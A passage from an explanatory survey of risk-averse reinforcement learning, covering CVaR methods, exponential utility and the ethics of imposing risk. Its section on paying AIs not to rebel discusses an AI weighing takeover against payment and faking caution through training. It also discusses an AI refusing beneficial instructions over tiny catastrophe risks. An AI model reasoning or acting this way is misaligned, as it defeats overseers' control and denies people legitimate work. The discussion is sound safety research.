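| c√V − J | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Probability of a return below 10 | holds | fails | fails | holds |
| Average shortfall below 10 | holds | fails | fails | holds |
| Minus VaR | holds | holds | holds | fails |
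| Minus CVaR | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Minus the worst return | holds | holds | holds | holds |

The third row fails monotonicity because of free lottery tickets like the one in the previous section. The two rows with a target fail translation because extra money reduces the measured risk only until the return reaches the target. A bonus of 40 on route B, for example, reduces the average shortfall by only 4.

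The failure of VaR is the best known. Suppose the owner sends two robots on independent trips along route B and measures VaR at the 15% level. Each robot fails with probability 0.1, so each has a VaR of 20. But at least one fails with probability 0.19, and the pair's total return is then −10 or worse. The pair's VaR is therefore −10, not the 40 obtained by adding the separate figures. A company that checked each robot separately would badly underestimate what the fleet could lose. CVaR at the same level is −13.3 for each robot and also for the pair, which is much better than the sum of −26.7. CVaR therefore reflects the benefit of diversification, while VaR makes it look harmful.

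The axioms were designed for financial risk, though, and do not suit every risk. Under homogeneity, a loss of 60 is exactly twice as bad as a loss of 30, even if only the larger loss would bankrupt the owner. Translation implies that enough extra profit can offset any danger. Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of a chemical plant that might explode, and think it inappropriate to include a penalty for the explosion in the return when human lives are at stake. An error probability does not fall when the plant earns more, which seems to be an advantage here.

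### The worst of many models

It is often easier to think of a coherent measure as the lowest expected return across a set of probability models. Every measure of this form is coherent, and under mild technical conditions the converse holds. Subadditivity, for example, follows because the worst model for two positions together can't be worse for either one than that position's own worst model.

For CVaR at level α, the set contains every model in which each outcome is at most 1/α times as likely as in the original model. At 20%, the factor is 5, so the probability of a bad trip can rise from 0.1 to 0.5. The expected return is then 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30 = −5, as before. At 10%, the probability can rise to 1, which gives an expected return of −30. For the mean, the set contains only the original model, and for the worst case it contains every model limited to the same possible outcomes.

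J minus the Gini deviation is also coherent. It equals the average of the smaller of two draws. For route B this is 10.5, which is what the expected return would be if the bad trip had a probability of 0.19.

This equivalence means that an agent that cares about its worst runs can behave exactly like one that distrusts its model, but it does not imply that CVaR protects against real errors in the model. The factor of 5 comes from the designer's choice of level, not from evidence that half the trips on route B might fail. If the model assigns a probability of zero to some disaster, multiplying by 5 leaves it at zero.

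### Learning from the worst runs

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, showed how to estimate the gradient of CVaR from sampled runs. With W for a run's return and z for its score, as before, the algorithm does the following:

1. It carries out N runs and sorts them by return.
2. It takes the return at position αN from the bottom, rounded up, as an estimate v of VaR.
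3. It adds up (W − v) × z over the runs with returns of v or less, and divides by αN.

For the coin-tossing robot at the 20% level, 5% of trips return −30, and the rest of the worst fifth return 10. VaR is also 10, so only the bad trips contribute to the gradient, which is 0.05 × (−40) × 0.5 / 0.2 = −5. Because the gradient is negative, the robot should take route B less often.

Subtracting v is essential. An ordinary policy gradient works with any constant subtracted from the return, or none, but here a change of policy also changes which runs belong to the tail. Suppose every trip's return were lower by 100, which should not affect the choice of route. Without the subtraction, the estimate would average 17.5 instead of −5, and the robot would learn to take the dangerous route more often. Estimating VaR from a finite batch still introduces a bias, but Tamar, Glassner and Mannor show that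 the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, and they prove convergence to a local optimum.

The method's main weakness is that it wastes most of its data. At the 5% level, it discards 95% of the runs. In Luo and Delage's maze experiment, the level is 10% and each batch contains 20 runs, so only two runs are in the tail. If v is the second-worst return, as in the original algorithm, that run has a weight of zero, so the whole update depends on the worst run.

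This causes two further problems. A run that went well because the agent did something clever is not in the tail, so the agent does not learn from it, which researchers call "blindness to success". And if all the worst runs have the same return, W − v is zero for each of them and the gradient vanishes. This happens easily early in training. In a maze with a limit of 100 steps, for example, an untrained agent may often wander until time runs out and get the same poor return each time.

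One remedy is importance sampling, in which the designer makes bad outcomes more common in the simulator and reduces their weight to compensate. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor report that this improved their results significantly. The method requires some control over the simulator's randomness. Other researchers begin with a risk-neutral agent and gradually lower α, but Mead and colleagues note that the agent may get stuck with the risk-neutral policy.

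### Using the runs that went well

Mead and colleagues keep every run and limit how much a good run can count. Their agent maximises the average of min(W, C), where C is a cap on the return W. They prove that if C is the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, any policy that maximises this average also has the best CVaR. The worst fraction α of runs can contribute at most α times the best CVaR to the average, and each of the other runs can contribute at most C. The policy with the best CVaR reaches both limits, so any policy that maximises the average must reach them too.

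For the robot at the 20% level, the best policy is route A and the right cap is 10. With that cap, route A scores 10 and route B scores 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6. Any cap between −30 and about 14.4 also leads to route A. A cap of 20 cuts nothing off, so the robot takes route B. With a cap of −30, the two routes tie, so the robot can't learn to prefer either one.

In practice the designer does not know C, so the algorithm moves the cap a little towards the current policy's VaR after each update, but never below a minimum that the designer sets. To spread the capped return over the steps, it rewards the agent only for changes in the capped running total.

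Mead and colleagues compared return capping with the original CVaR gradient and with CVaR-PPO, their own version, which trains a standard algorithm on only the worst runs.

- **Betting:** The agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each of which it wins with probability 0.8. An agent that maximises J bets everything each time, so it wins 1,008 tokens about a quarter of the time and otherwise loses all 16. At the 20% level, the original method learned to bet almost nothing. Return capping did better than both rivals.
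- **Driving:** At the 5% level, CVaR-PPO learned about as well as return capping in six runs of eight, but in the other two it never learned to reach the destination.
- **Guarded maze:** The short path passes a guard who is there 20% of the time and imposes a penalty that averages 32. At the 5% level, return capping found the safe path in all six training runs, CVaR-PPO in two and the original method in none.

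They also corrected a weakness in the usual LunarLander test, where the extra reward for landing on the right is noisy but averages zero, so a cautious agent gives up nothing on average by landing on the left. In their version, the extra reward averages 70, with a standard deviation of 100. Agents trained with return capping still learned to land on the left. However, the method needed a minimum cap taken from a fully trained risk-neutral agent, which took another 400,000 steps to train.

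The minimum cap also mattered a great deal in the mazes. The recommended value from the proof gave poor results because the agent settled on the short path and never discovered the safe one. Mead and colleagues think a lower cap worked better because it gives the agent no reason to prefer short paths to long ones early in training, so the agent keeps exploring.

Luo and Delage leave the objective alone and estimate part of it in another way. CVaR is an average of VaRs, so they maximise a weighted sum of CVaR and the average VaR over levels from 0 to α, which are the same number. The benefit is that VaR can be learned step by step. A critic predicts the quantiles of the return from each state, and the method uses them as follows:

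1. At the start of a run, it picks a level between 0 and α at random. The critic's prediction at that level becomes the target for the run.
2. After each reward, it subtracts the reward from the target, allows for discounting, and looks up the level in the new state at which the critic predicts the remaining target.
3. It makes an action more likely if the results tend to be better than the predicted quantile, and less likely if they tend to be worse.

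Every step of every run contributes, including successful runs. It is not known whether the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point, but the designer can gradually reduce their weight to zero and finish with the plain CVaR gradient.

In tests with ten training runs per task, the combined method learned the cautious path in the maze quickly and reliably, while the plain CVaR gradient failed because its gradient vanished. In LunarLander at the 20% level, the combined method was the only one whose rate of landing on the quiet side approached 100%. With an inverted pendulum, it earned high returns and consistently avoided the noisy region, while the plain CVaR gradient was cautious but slow, and return capping earned high returns but did not consistently avoid the noisy region.

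Some of the advantage over return capping may come from the set-up. In the maze, Luo and Delage gave return capping the theoretically correct cap, which had worked poorly as a minimum in Mead and colleagues' mazes. They also used a simpler training algorithm than Mead and colleagues did. Their version of LunarLander offers no extra reward for landing on the noisy side, so it doesn't show whether an agent trained with their method would give up reward for safety.

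### Risk measured once or at every step

The CVaR discussed so far applies to the return of the whole run and is called static CVaR. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002), in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, argue that risk over several periods raises new questions, partly because information arrives along the way. The alternative to static CVaR is to measure risk afresh at each step. The agent works backwards from the end, applying a risk measure at each step to the next reward plus the risk-adjusted value of the next state.

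The two measures can rank the routes differently. Suppose the robot makes 100 independent trips and the CVaR level is 20%. If it always takes route B, the static CVaR of its total return is about 1,280, compared with 1,000 for route A, because good and bad trips largely balance out, even in the worst fifth of runs. The step-by-step measure counts each trip on route B as −5, for a total of −500. A robot that measures risk this way takes route A no matter how many trips it makes.

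Static CVaR multiplies the probability of any whole run by at most 5. Step-by-step CVaR can apply a factor of up to 5 on every trip, as if half of all trips failed indefinitely. Mead and colleagues prefer the static version because its risk level is easier to interpret, and they note that the step-by-step version can be too cautious or too optimistic.

Static CVaR is harder to plan for because, as with variance, the agent has to track its running total and may change its plans partway through. A robot that planned to take route B for 100 trips would choose route A if it planned again before the last one. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) studies step-by-step measures that avoid both problems. These measures are time-consistent: if two plans have the same losses now and one is no riskier from the next step onwards,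 whatever happens, then it is no riskier now. Dynamic programming works again, and the best policy depends only on the time and the current state.

To learn such a policy, the agent has to estimate a risk measure at every step, and most risk measures are not plain averages. In a paper revised in November 2026, Ruszczyński and Zhang propose drawing a small batch of N possible next states, taking the worst, and averaging this over many batches. With N = 2, this is J minus the Gini deviation, applied one step at a time. The estimate is unbiased, but the agent needs a simulator that can produce several next states from the same state and action.

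They also bound the regret, which is how much worse the agent does in total than the best policy while it learns, measured by the step-by-step risk. The bound grows with the square root of the number of runs, which is normal, but also with N to the power H − 1, where H is the number of steps. For N = 2, this factor is 128 with 8 steps and about 6 × 10²⁹ with 100. Caution compounds here as it did over the robot's 100 trips. A better proof might reduce the factor for some measures, but Ruszczyński and Zhang cite a lower bound for a related measure showing that exponential growth is in general unavoidable.

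Their experiments therefore have at most eight steps, and the effects are small. In a task that assigns workers to jobs as the jobs arrive, with fixed rewards, the cautious policy lowered the mean by 0.7% and the standard deviation by 3.8%. When a job could fail and earn nothing, it lowered them by 1.0% and 1.2%. In an eight-step task that divides a budget among options with unknown rewards, the reductions were 0.4% and 2.8%. Ruszczyński and Zhang say the differences in the first task are small because its risk is hard to control. An owner who fears losses would care more about the worst runs, which these means and standard deviations do not show. Those runs appear in graphs of the full distribution of returns, which the paper includes for the first task and for a four-step version of the second.

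### Critics that predict a whole distribution

Distributional methods train a critic to predict the full distribution of the return from each state, as a list of quantiles or as probabilities over a fixed grid of returns. From this prediction, the designer can compute CVaR or any other measure that depends only on the distribution. But an agent that always picks the action with the best CVaR for the rest of the run ignores what it has already earned, so in general it does not maximise static CVaR, which is the CVaR of the whole run's return. According to Mead and colleagues, most of this research concerns step-by-step CVaR.

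In October 2026, *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* compared several rules for turning such a distribution into a score for each action. The agents had to steer a simulated four-legged robot through two mazes, one where teleporters moved the robot at random and one where the data came from noisy exploration. The researchers tuned most of the rules separately for each task and averaged the results over five training runs. The entropic rule in the table is based on an exponential average.

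| Rule for scoring actions | Success with teleporters | Success with noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 38% | 84% |
| CVaR | 54% | 2% |
| Entropic | 44% | 86% |
| Sharpe ratio | 25% | 64% |
| Mean-variance | 46% | 85% |
| The paper's own rule | 71% | 93% |

The paper's own rule reduces the weight of high returns gradually, and a parameter δ controls how strongly. It closely approximates the average of the lowest of δ + 1 draws. With δ = 1, this average is again J minus the Gini deviation, and with the usual δ = 2 it would give route B a score of 6.45. Although the paper calls the rule variance-averse, it approximates a coherent risk measure and is closely related to the batches that Ruszczyński and Zhang use.

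CVaR came second with the teleporters and almost always failed with the noisy data. It probably failed because it was too cautious, since the success rate of the paper's own rule also fell to zero on one noisy-data task when δ was 5 or more. But these scores are the percentage of runs in which the robot reached its goal, so a robot that stands still and harms nothing scores zero, and a dangerous route to the goal scores as well as a safe one.

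## Can caution be written into the agent's utility function?

The robot's owner might avoid route B because losing 30 would hurt more than an extra 10 would help. Economists describe this with a utility function u, which assigns a value u(W) to each return W. If each extra unit of return adds less utility than the one before, returns have diminishing marginal utility, and the graph of u flattens as it rises. A person with such a curve prefers a guaranteed 15 to any gamble that averages 15, because falling short of 15 lowers utility more than exceeding it by the same amount raises it.

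The agent then maximises the average of u(W) over runs, which is ordinary expected utility theory. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose choices between gambles satisfy four axioms behaves as if it maximised the average of some utility function. Nothing in the axioms requires the function to be a straight line, so a risk-averse agent can satisfy all four. (Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory allows other kinds of risk aversion but gives up one of the axioms.)

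Penalised variance does not fit this theory because it contains the square of an average. Expected utility is a plain average, so a single run gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient, u(W) × z. If u always rises with W, the agent never prefers a dominated option to the one that dominates it. The payoff W − β′W² from the section on policy search is also a utility function, but it falls once W exceeds 1/(2β′). With β′ = 1/70, it peaks at W = 35, so an agent would rather have 35 than 40.

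### Exponential utility and its approximation

The curve that suits step-by-step planning best is the exponential one:

u(W) = −exp(−βW)

The positive number β sets how cautious the agent is. Utility approaches zero as returns increase but has no lower bound, so very bad returns can count almost without limit.

Utilities are hard to interpret, so it helps to convert them back into returns. The certainty equivalent C is the guaranteed return that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. It satisfies exp(−βC) = E[exp(−βW)], and taking logarithms gives

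C = −(1/β) × ln E[exp(−βW)]

This is the entropic risk measure, written so that higher is better. With β = 0.05, a good trip on route B contributes exp(−1) = 0.368 and a bad trip contributes exp(1.5) = 4.482. The average is 0.9 × 0.368 + 0.1 × 4.482 = 0.779, so C is about 5.0. Route A's outcome is certain, so its C is 10, and the robot takes route A.

To see how this relates to mean and variance, replace exp(−βW) by the first terms of its series, 1 − βW + β²W²/2. Since E[W²] = V + J², the average is 1 − βJ + β²(V + J²)/2. The logarithm of 1 + x is roughly x − x²/2, and the terms in J² cancel, which leaves

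C ≈ J − (β/2) × V

The objective J − λV therefore approximates exponential utility, with λ = β/2. The approximation is exact for a normal distribution, and otherwise accurate when β times the distance of every possible return from J is well below 1. On route B, that product is 0.05 × 45 = 2.25 for a bad trip, and the approximation gives 15 − 0.025 × 225, or about 9.4, almost twice the true value. The next table compares four gambles at β = 0.05, all with a mean of 15 and a variance of 225.

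| Return | Mean-variance score | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Route B: 20, or −30 with probability 0.1 | 9.4 | 5.0 |
| 0 or 30 at even odds | 9.4 | 9.8 |
| Normal distribution | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 10, or 60 with probability 0.1 | 9.4 | 11.9 |

The approximation goes wrong on route B because of the rare large loss. An exponential grows much faster than a square, so the bad trip accounts for 58% of the average in the exact formula although it happens only one time in ten. The next term of the series, which depends on the average cubed deviation from J, lowers the score by another 3.75. The error can change the choice of route, since route B stops being preferred once β passes about 0.030 under the exact rule, but only at 0.044 under the approximation.

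The gamble that loses 1,000 about once in a million tries and otherwise gains 0.001 has a mean-variance score of −0.025, the same as a coin flip between 1 and −1, but its exact value under exponential utility is about −724. Exponential utility corrects both main faults of variance, since it never penalises good luck and gives rare disasters heavy weight. But an agent learning from samples would almost never see the event that determines this value. And if the chance of a loss falls more slowly than exponentially with its size, as in many models of financial losses, the average that exponential utility uses is infinite, so it ranks every such gamble equally badly.

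Like λ, β depends on the units of reward. Doubling every reward more than doubles the measured risk of a gamble, so the entropic measure violates the coherence axiom that requires risk to scale in proportion to reward.

Lee, Park and Shin, in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, treat the entropic measure, mean-variance and CVaR as special cases of one formula, the optimised certainty equivalent. For returns, it is the largest value of

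y + E[v(W − y)]

over all targets y, where v is a curve that scores the distance from the target. If v(t) = t − λt², the best target is J and the result is J − λV. An exponential curve gives the entropic measure, and a curve that is zero for gains and −1/α per unit of shortfall gives CVaR. The three measures therefore differ only in v. The quadratic curve is the only one of them that ever turns downwards, and that is why variance penalises good luck.

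### Planning one step at a time

Howard and Matheson showed in 1972, in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, that exponential utility allows a version of dynamic programming. The reason is that an exponential turns sums into products. If r is the next reward and W′ the return after it, then

exp(−β(r + W′)) = exp(−βr) × exp(−βW′)

Rewards already collected multiply the score of every remaining option by the same positive number, so they cannot change which option is best, and the agent can forget them. Without discounting, the value of a state satisfies

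C(s) = the largest value, over actions, of −(1/β) × ln E[exp(−β(r + C(s′)))]

This is a Bellman equation with an exponential average in place of the ordinary one. Marthe and colleagues found that dynamic programming can optimise this family of objectives exactly. With discounting, the later return enters as γW′, so at the next step the agent faces the same problem with βγ in place of β. Its caution about the remaining return therefore fades over time, and the best policy depends on the time as well as the state. With γ = 0.99, β falls to about 37% of its starting value after 100 steps.

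Other utility functions require the agent to remember more. Suppose the owner's utility is the logarithm of total wealth. The owner prefers route B with 100 in the bank, but route A with 35, because a bad trip on route B would then leave only 5. A robot acting for this owner has to know how much it has earned so far. Xia and Yu, and Ávila Pires and colleagues, add this running total to the state.

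Exponential utility is convenient, but it makes the value of a series of independent gambles equal to the sum of their separate values. This means 100 trips on route B are worth about 499, compared with 1,000 for route A, so the robot refuses route B however often it travels. An owner who expects luck to even out will find this too cautious.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose that companies train AIs to be risk-averse about the resources the AIs themselves control, such as money and computing power. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. With the risk-aversion parameter β set to 0.01 per dollar, their main example, the coin flip is worth only about $38 to the AI.

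The proposal is meant for an AI that turns out misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. If it gains nothing by cooperating, it has little to lose by trying to seize control. The company could pay it to cooperate, but an AI with linear utility and a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe. An AI with exponential utility would accept a much smaller payment because its utility has a ceiling.

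Suppose that the AI expects a rebellion to succeed with probability 0.5 and to leave it with nothing otherwise. If it cooperates, it thinks the company will keep a promise to pay x dollars with probability 0.51. Adding 1 to the utility function makes it run from 0 to 1 without changing any choice. The AI then cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This holds once x exceeds 100 × ln 51, or about $393, however large the prize for rebelling. Paid as a steady wage, with future pay discounted at 10% a year, that is about 10 cents a day. If the AI put the chance of payment at 60%, $180 would be enough, and at 50.1% it would need about $622. At 50% or less, no offer would be large enough.

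The proposal's central condition is therefore that the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. The AI's caution must also fall within a certain range, though a wide one. An AI with β = 0.1 would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394. At the other extreme, an AI with β = 0.000001 would have to be offered about $3.94 million, which Thornley and MacAskill think a company could afford for a very capable AI.

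One reason to prefer exponential utility to other risk-averse utility functions is that the AI's choices don't depend on its wealth. It does not take more risks as it gets richer, and trainers can tell which choice to reward without knowing what the AI already owns or expects to receive.

In one of their training methods, the trainer keeps the ordinary reinforcement learning reward but also pays the AI at each step, choosing the amounts so that the utility of its total pay rises in proportion to its return. If each unit of reward must add 0.1 to utility and β is 0.01, the AI gets $10.54 for the first unit, $11.78 for the second and $69.31 for the ninth. A policy that maximises J then also maximises the expected utility of the money. The AI learns nothing about risk from this if the return can take only two values, since any agent would try for the higher one.

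The caution here is a safeguard against bad goals, not a moral judgement about risk, and the calculation leaves out the harm that a rebellion would do to people. If the probabilities were reversed, with rebellion having a 51% chance of succeeding and payment a 50% chance, the same AI would rebel if the prize were large enough.

### Objections and replies

A very powerful AI might be almost certain that it could take over, and then no payment would work. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but they expect less powerful AIs to come first and hope to pay those to reveal their true goals and help align later ones. Some critics of the idea would rather have early AIs that gamble on a takeover, because a weak AI's failed attempt would be a much clearer warning than a quiet confession. But there is a real chance that the attempt would succeed.

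The AI must also believe the company's promises, but the company controls most of what the AI sees, and people often make AIs fake offers. Thornley and MacAskill recommend actually paying from the start, including during training, and keeping channels in which nobody ever makes a false offer. Small payments help because the company can easily build a record of making them. They also make it harder for outsiders to buy the AI's loyalty, since a larger offer does not make up for being less credible.

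Such an AI need not be too timid to be useful, because its caution concerns its own resources. Hedge fund traders are usually cautious with their own money, but their bonuses encourage them to take risks with the fund's. A company could structure an AI's pay in the same way. For work that is hard to judge, such as safety research, the company could promise to pay a bonus once it can evaluate the results.

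Few people would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe, and a sophisticated AI might reason its way out of doing so. Thornley and MacAskill agree that the choice looks unwise, but they argue that nothing would push the AI to change. Its preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so nobody can lead it through a series of trades that is sure to leave it worse off. The usual argument that luck evens out over many gambles doesn't apply either, because an exponential agent that dislikes each of a set of independent gambles also dislikes the whole set, which is why the robot stayed on route A.

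The most serious difficulty arises because exponential utility has no lower bound. An AI that valued human welfare on the same exponential curve might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people greatly, because it added a tiny risk of some terrible future. Thornley and MacAskill say the AI might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates. Paying the AI partly offsets the problem, because it can spend the money to soften a catastrophe. But if an instruction made a very unlikely catastrophe 1,000 times more likely, the AI would obey only if it was more than 99.9% sure of receiving and spending its pay in the event of catastrophe. Thornley and MacAskill admit that payment does not completely solve the problem, and advise companies not to combine exponential risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

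### Does caution learned on small gambles carry over?

Companies can train an AI on gambles over small sums, but they cannot safely let it practise on real chances to seize power, so the caution it learns from the gambles has to carry over. An AI with long-term goals of its own might also fake caution until training ends. Thornley and MacAskill hope that a simple utility curve is quick to learn, so that an AI becomes cautious before it can fake it.

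An experiment presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML tested the change of scale directly. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. Thornley was one of the researchers. The target was exponential utility with β = 0.01. They then offered the model hypothetical choices between a safer "cooperate" option and a riskier one with a far larger possible prize, at stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude higher. They compared four methods:

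- **Supervised fine-tuning:** the model learns to imitate 1,000 worked answers.
- **Tie training:** the same, but in 300 of the questions two or more options are exactly tied for best.
- **Direct preference optimisation:** the model learns from 600 pairs of answers, each with a cautious answer to prefer over one that maximises the average.
- **Activation steering:** the researchers add a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it answers.

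| Method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 70% |
| Tie training | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

The effects also appeared in larger and smaller Qwen models and in models from two other families. A separate reward model, which scores answers instead of writing them, ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6% of pairs. Much of the caution therefore carried over, but even with the best methods, the model still chose the risky option about three times in ten. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this is too inconsistent for a reliable failsafe.

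The test may also be easier than the gap in scale suggests. One of its medium-stakes questions offers a choice between a 14% chance of losing $70,000 and otherwise gaining $28,000, and a 22% chance of losing $70,000 and otherwise gaining $890,000. The first option earns about $14,000 on average and the second about $679,000, but the target agent takes the first. With β = 0.01, the loss weighs so heavily that only its probability affects the choice. A model can therefore answer correctly by always picking the option with the smaller chance of the worst result, without learning the curve.

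*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, gives some reason to suspect that models learned the format of the questions. The researchers retrained four newer models to compare the earlier methods, which were based on examples, with a new one. In the new method, a copy of the model reads a description of a risk-averse character, and a student model learns to answer as this teacher would, without seeing the description. The practice questions were open-ended situations rather than menus of gambles. When the researchers later replaced the menu in the test with a budget to divide freely, models trained on examples often staked all of it on the gamble.

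Across four variations on the original format, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the same choice as the target agent 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the earlier methods. On the two Gemma models, the earlier methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious after character training and turned down every gamble in a set designed to be only slightly worth taking. All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate over later reward, which Dhoot and colleagues had not intended.

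Ordinary training already affects attitudes to risk. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, a study of 50 language models, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty makes models more risk-averse, and they warn that this can discourage worthwhile risks. But in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found that most of the newest models are close to risk-neutral on small gambles, apparently because they calculate the average payoff. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are exceptions, and Opus 5.5 often refuses to choose.

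They also varied the stakes. Each gamble had an equal chance of paying half or one and a half times its average, and the averages ranged from $10 to $10 million. Qwen3-8B stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout, which is consistent with its choosing the safe option 2% of the time before training. Four frontier models grew more cautious as the stakes rose. The most cautious, Claude Sonnet 5, would give up about 10% of the average to avoid a gamble averaging $10 and 24% to avoid one averaging $10 million.

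This falls far short of the behaviour that Thornley and MacAskill want, although it looks similar. An agent with β = 0.01 would give up about 1% of the average payoff at $10 and almost 50%, the most this gamble allows, at $10 million. Sonnet's answers match a β of about 0.08 at $10 and about 0.0000002 at $10 million. By this measure, its caution falls by a factor of several hundred thousand over the range, and it might fall further with the larger prizes at stake in a rebellion.

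Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers to questions about lotteries may not predict how it acts on its own. A model might take a small certain sum because it dislikes risk or because it has little use for more money, and its answer does not show which. Either reason would help a deal that offers the model a small payment not to rebel, provided that the reason still held when the money and the opportunity to rebel were real.

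## What is missing when risk is only a statistic of the agent's return?

A bad trip on route B has so far meant a return of −30, whatever happened on the way. Suppose that in one version the robot falls down some steps and its owner pays for the repair. In another version it hits a pedestrian whom nobody had warned, and compensation costs the owner the same amount. Most people would think this difference matters when choosing a route, but the measures of risk in use give both versions the same score. The argument is short:

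1. In both versions the return is 20 with probability 0.9 and −30 with probability 0.1.
2. Law-invariant measures, including all those that Luo and colleagues discuss and the average of any utility function, depend on nothing else.
3. Route B therefore has the same variance, Gini deviation and CVaR whoever gets hurt.

A more cautious agent still avoids a repair bill and an injured pedestrian to exactly the same degree if both lower its return by the same amount. Because these measures depend only on the agent's return, they can't account for who benefits from the trip, whether the pedestrian agreed to the risk, or whether somebody caused the accident on purpose or through neglect.

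Per-step reward variance and step-by-step CVaR also depend on when rewards arrive, but the rewards can arrive at the same moments in both versions. Geibel and Wysotzki's error probability depends on which states the designer has marked as errors, so it can count injuries separately from repair bills. This is an advantage, but the measure still does not distinguish a volunteer in a safety trial from an unsuspecting passer-by unless the designer marks those cases separately too.

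*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two medical treatments that put the same people at risk and lead to the same number of deaths. Without treatment, half of all patients die of the disease. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Since 80% survive under either treatment, any statistic of survival is the same for both. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it. Treatment 1 kills nobody, and Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour it.

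They propose subtracting a penalty for harm from the patient's utility, where harm means how much better off the patient would have been under some default, such as no treatment. This requires a causal model, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Two treatments could both raise survival from 50% to 80%, yet one might kill no patients who would have lived without it, while the other kills 20% of all patients in this way. A critique with the same main title, *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), points out that trials can only put bounds on the percentage killed in this way. It contrasts the counterfactual definition with "interventionist harm", which compares utility across a whole population. By that standard neither treatment is harmful, since both raise survival.

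### Risks that people impose on others

Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that professional risk analysis has a similar gap. Analysts usually define risk as the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its severity, as if they needed no information beyond probabilities and outcomes. Hansson objects that it also matters whether people take a risk, run it or impose it on others. Risking your own life to make a fortune is different from risking someone else's life to make one. Hansson's entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares throwing a brick down at a person with throwing one off a tall building without checking whether anyone is below. A probability calculation does not obviously express the moral difference between these acts.

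Moral theories mostly judge actions whose results are known. Hansson asks how the main theories could extend to uncertain results and finds difficulties with each.

Utilitarianism judges actions by the total welfare they produce. If only actual results count, an engineer who leaves a bridge with a 50% chance of collapse has acted rightly as long as it happens to hold. The usual alternative is to maximise expected utility. This works well when chance averages out over many cases. If compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 to 300 a year, about 100 more people will in fact survive each year. It gives less guidance for a unique event, and it ignores how a risk is distributed among people. In one of Hansson's examples, a repairman can stop a gas leak in a factory but has a 90% chance of dying. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance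 of dying. Expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so maximising expected utility requires sending the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational decision-maker may refuse, because sending the repairman would be unfair to him.

Ten expected deaths are a lot to accept for the sake of fairness, and many people would send the repairman. The encyclopedia entry has a case in which the expected numbers of deaths are nearly equal. Either one person faces a 90% chance of death (0.9 expected deaths) or 100 people face a 1% chance each (1 expected death). Penalising variance makes the unequal option look even better, because the variance of the number of deaths is 0.09 if one person bears the risk and 0.99 if 100 people bear independent risks.

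Theories of duties and rights have trouble with small probabilities. If the pedestrian has a right that nobody injure her, she may also have a right that nobody expose her to any chance of injury, but then nobody could drive through her town. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, explains why it doesn't help to set a threshold below which a risk infringes no right. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000. Somebody picks a six-chamber revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which contains a bullet, aims it at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The risk that it fires is one in 600,000, and with enough guns it would be lower than the risk of starting a fatal fire by making toast. Yet anyone would be entitled to use force to stop the shooter, but not to stop a person making toast.

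The shooter's intentions do not explain the difference. Smith imagines a shooter who doesn't want to endanger anyone and pulls the trigger only because a third party has promised a slice of toast. This shooter's conduct is hardly any better. Smith suggests that the relevant kind of risk depends on how normal the harm would be, as well as how probable. Roughly, a toaster killing the neighbour would need a special explanation, but a gun firing when someone pulls the trigger would not.

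A threshold also permits a large total risk if it is spread over enough people. In an example that Smith takes from David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical either in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who then has a one in 1,000 chance of harm, or in a river, where each of a million people downstream has a one in a million chance. A threshold between these figures allows only the river, although the chance that it harms somebody is about 63% if the risks are independent. Similarly, a company with a large fleet of robots could stay below the threshold for every pedestrian in a city and still be almost certain to injure one. McCarthy proposes instead that every risk infringes a right, but good enough reasons can justify it. Critics reply that rights are worth very little if wanting toast is enough to outweigh them.

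Contract theories rely on consent. If the consent must be actual, each resident can veto everyone else's car, and society comes to a halt. If it is hypothetical, the theory needs an account of how people would choose without knowing their own place in society. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, while John Harsanyi thought they would maximise expected utility. This is again the choice between optimising the worst case and optimising J, and the idea of a contract does not settle it.

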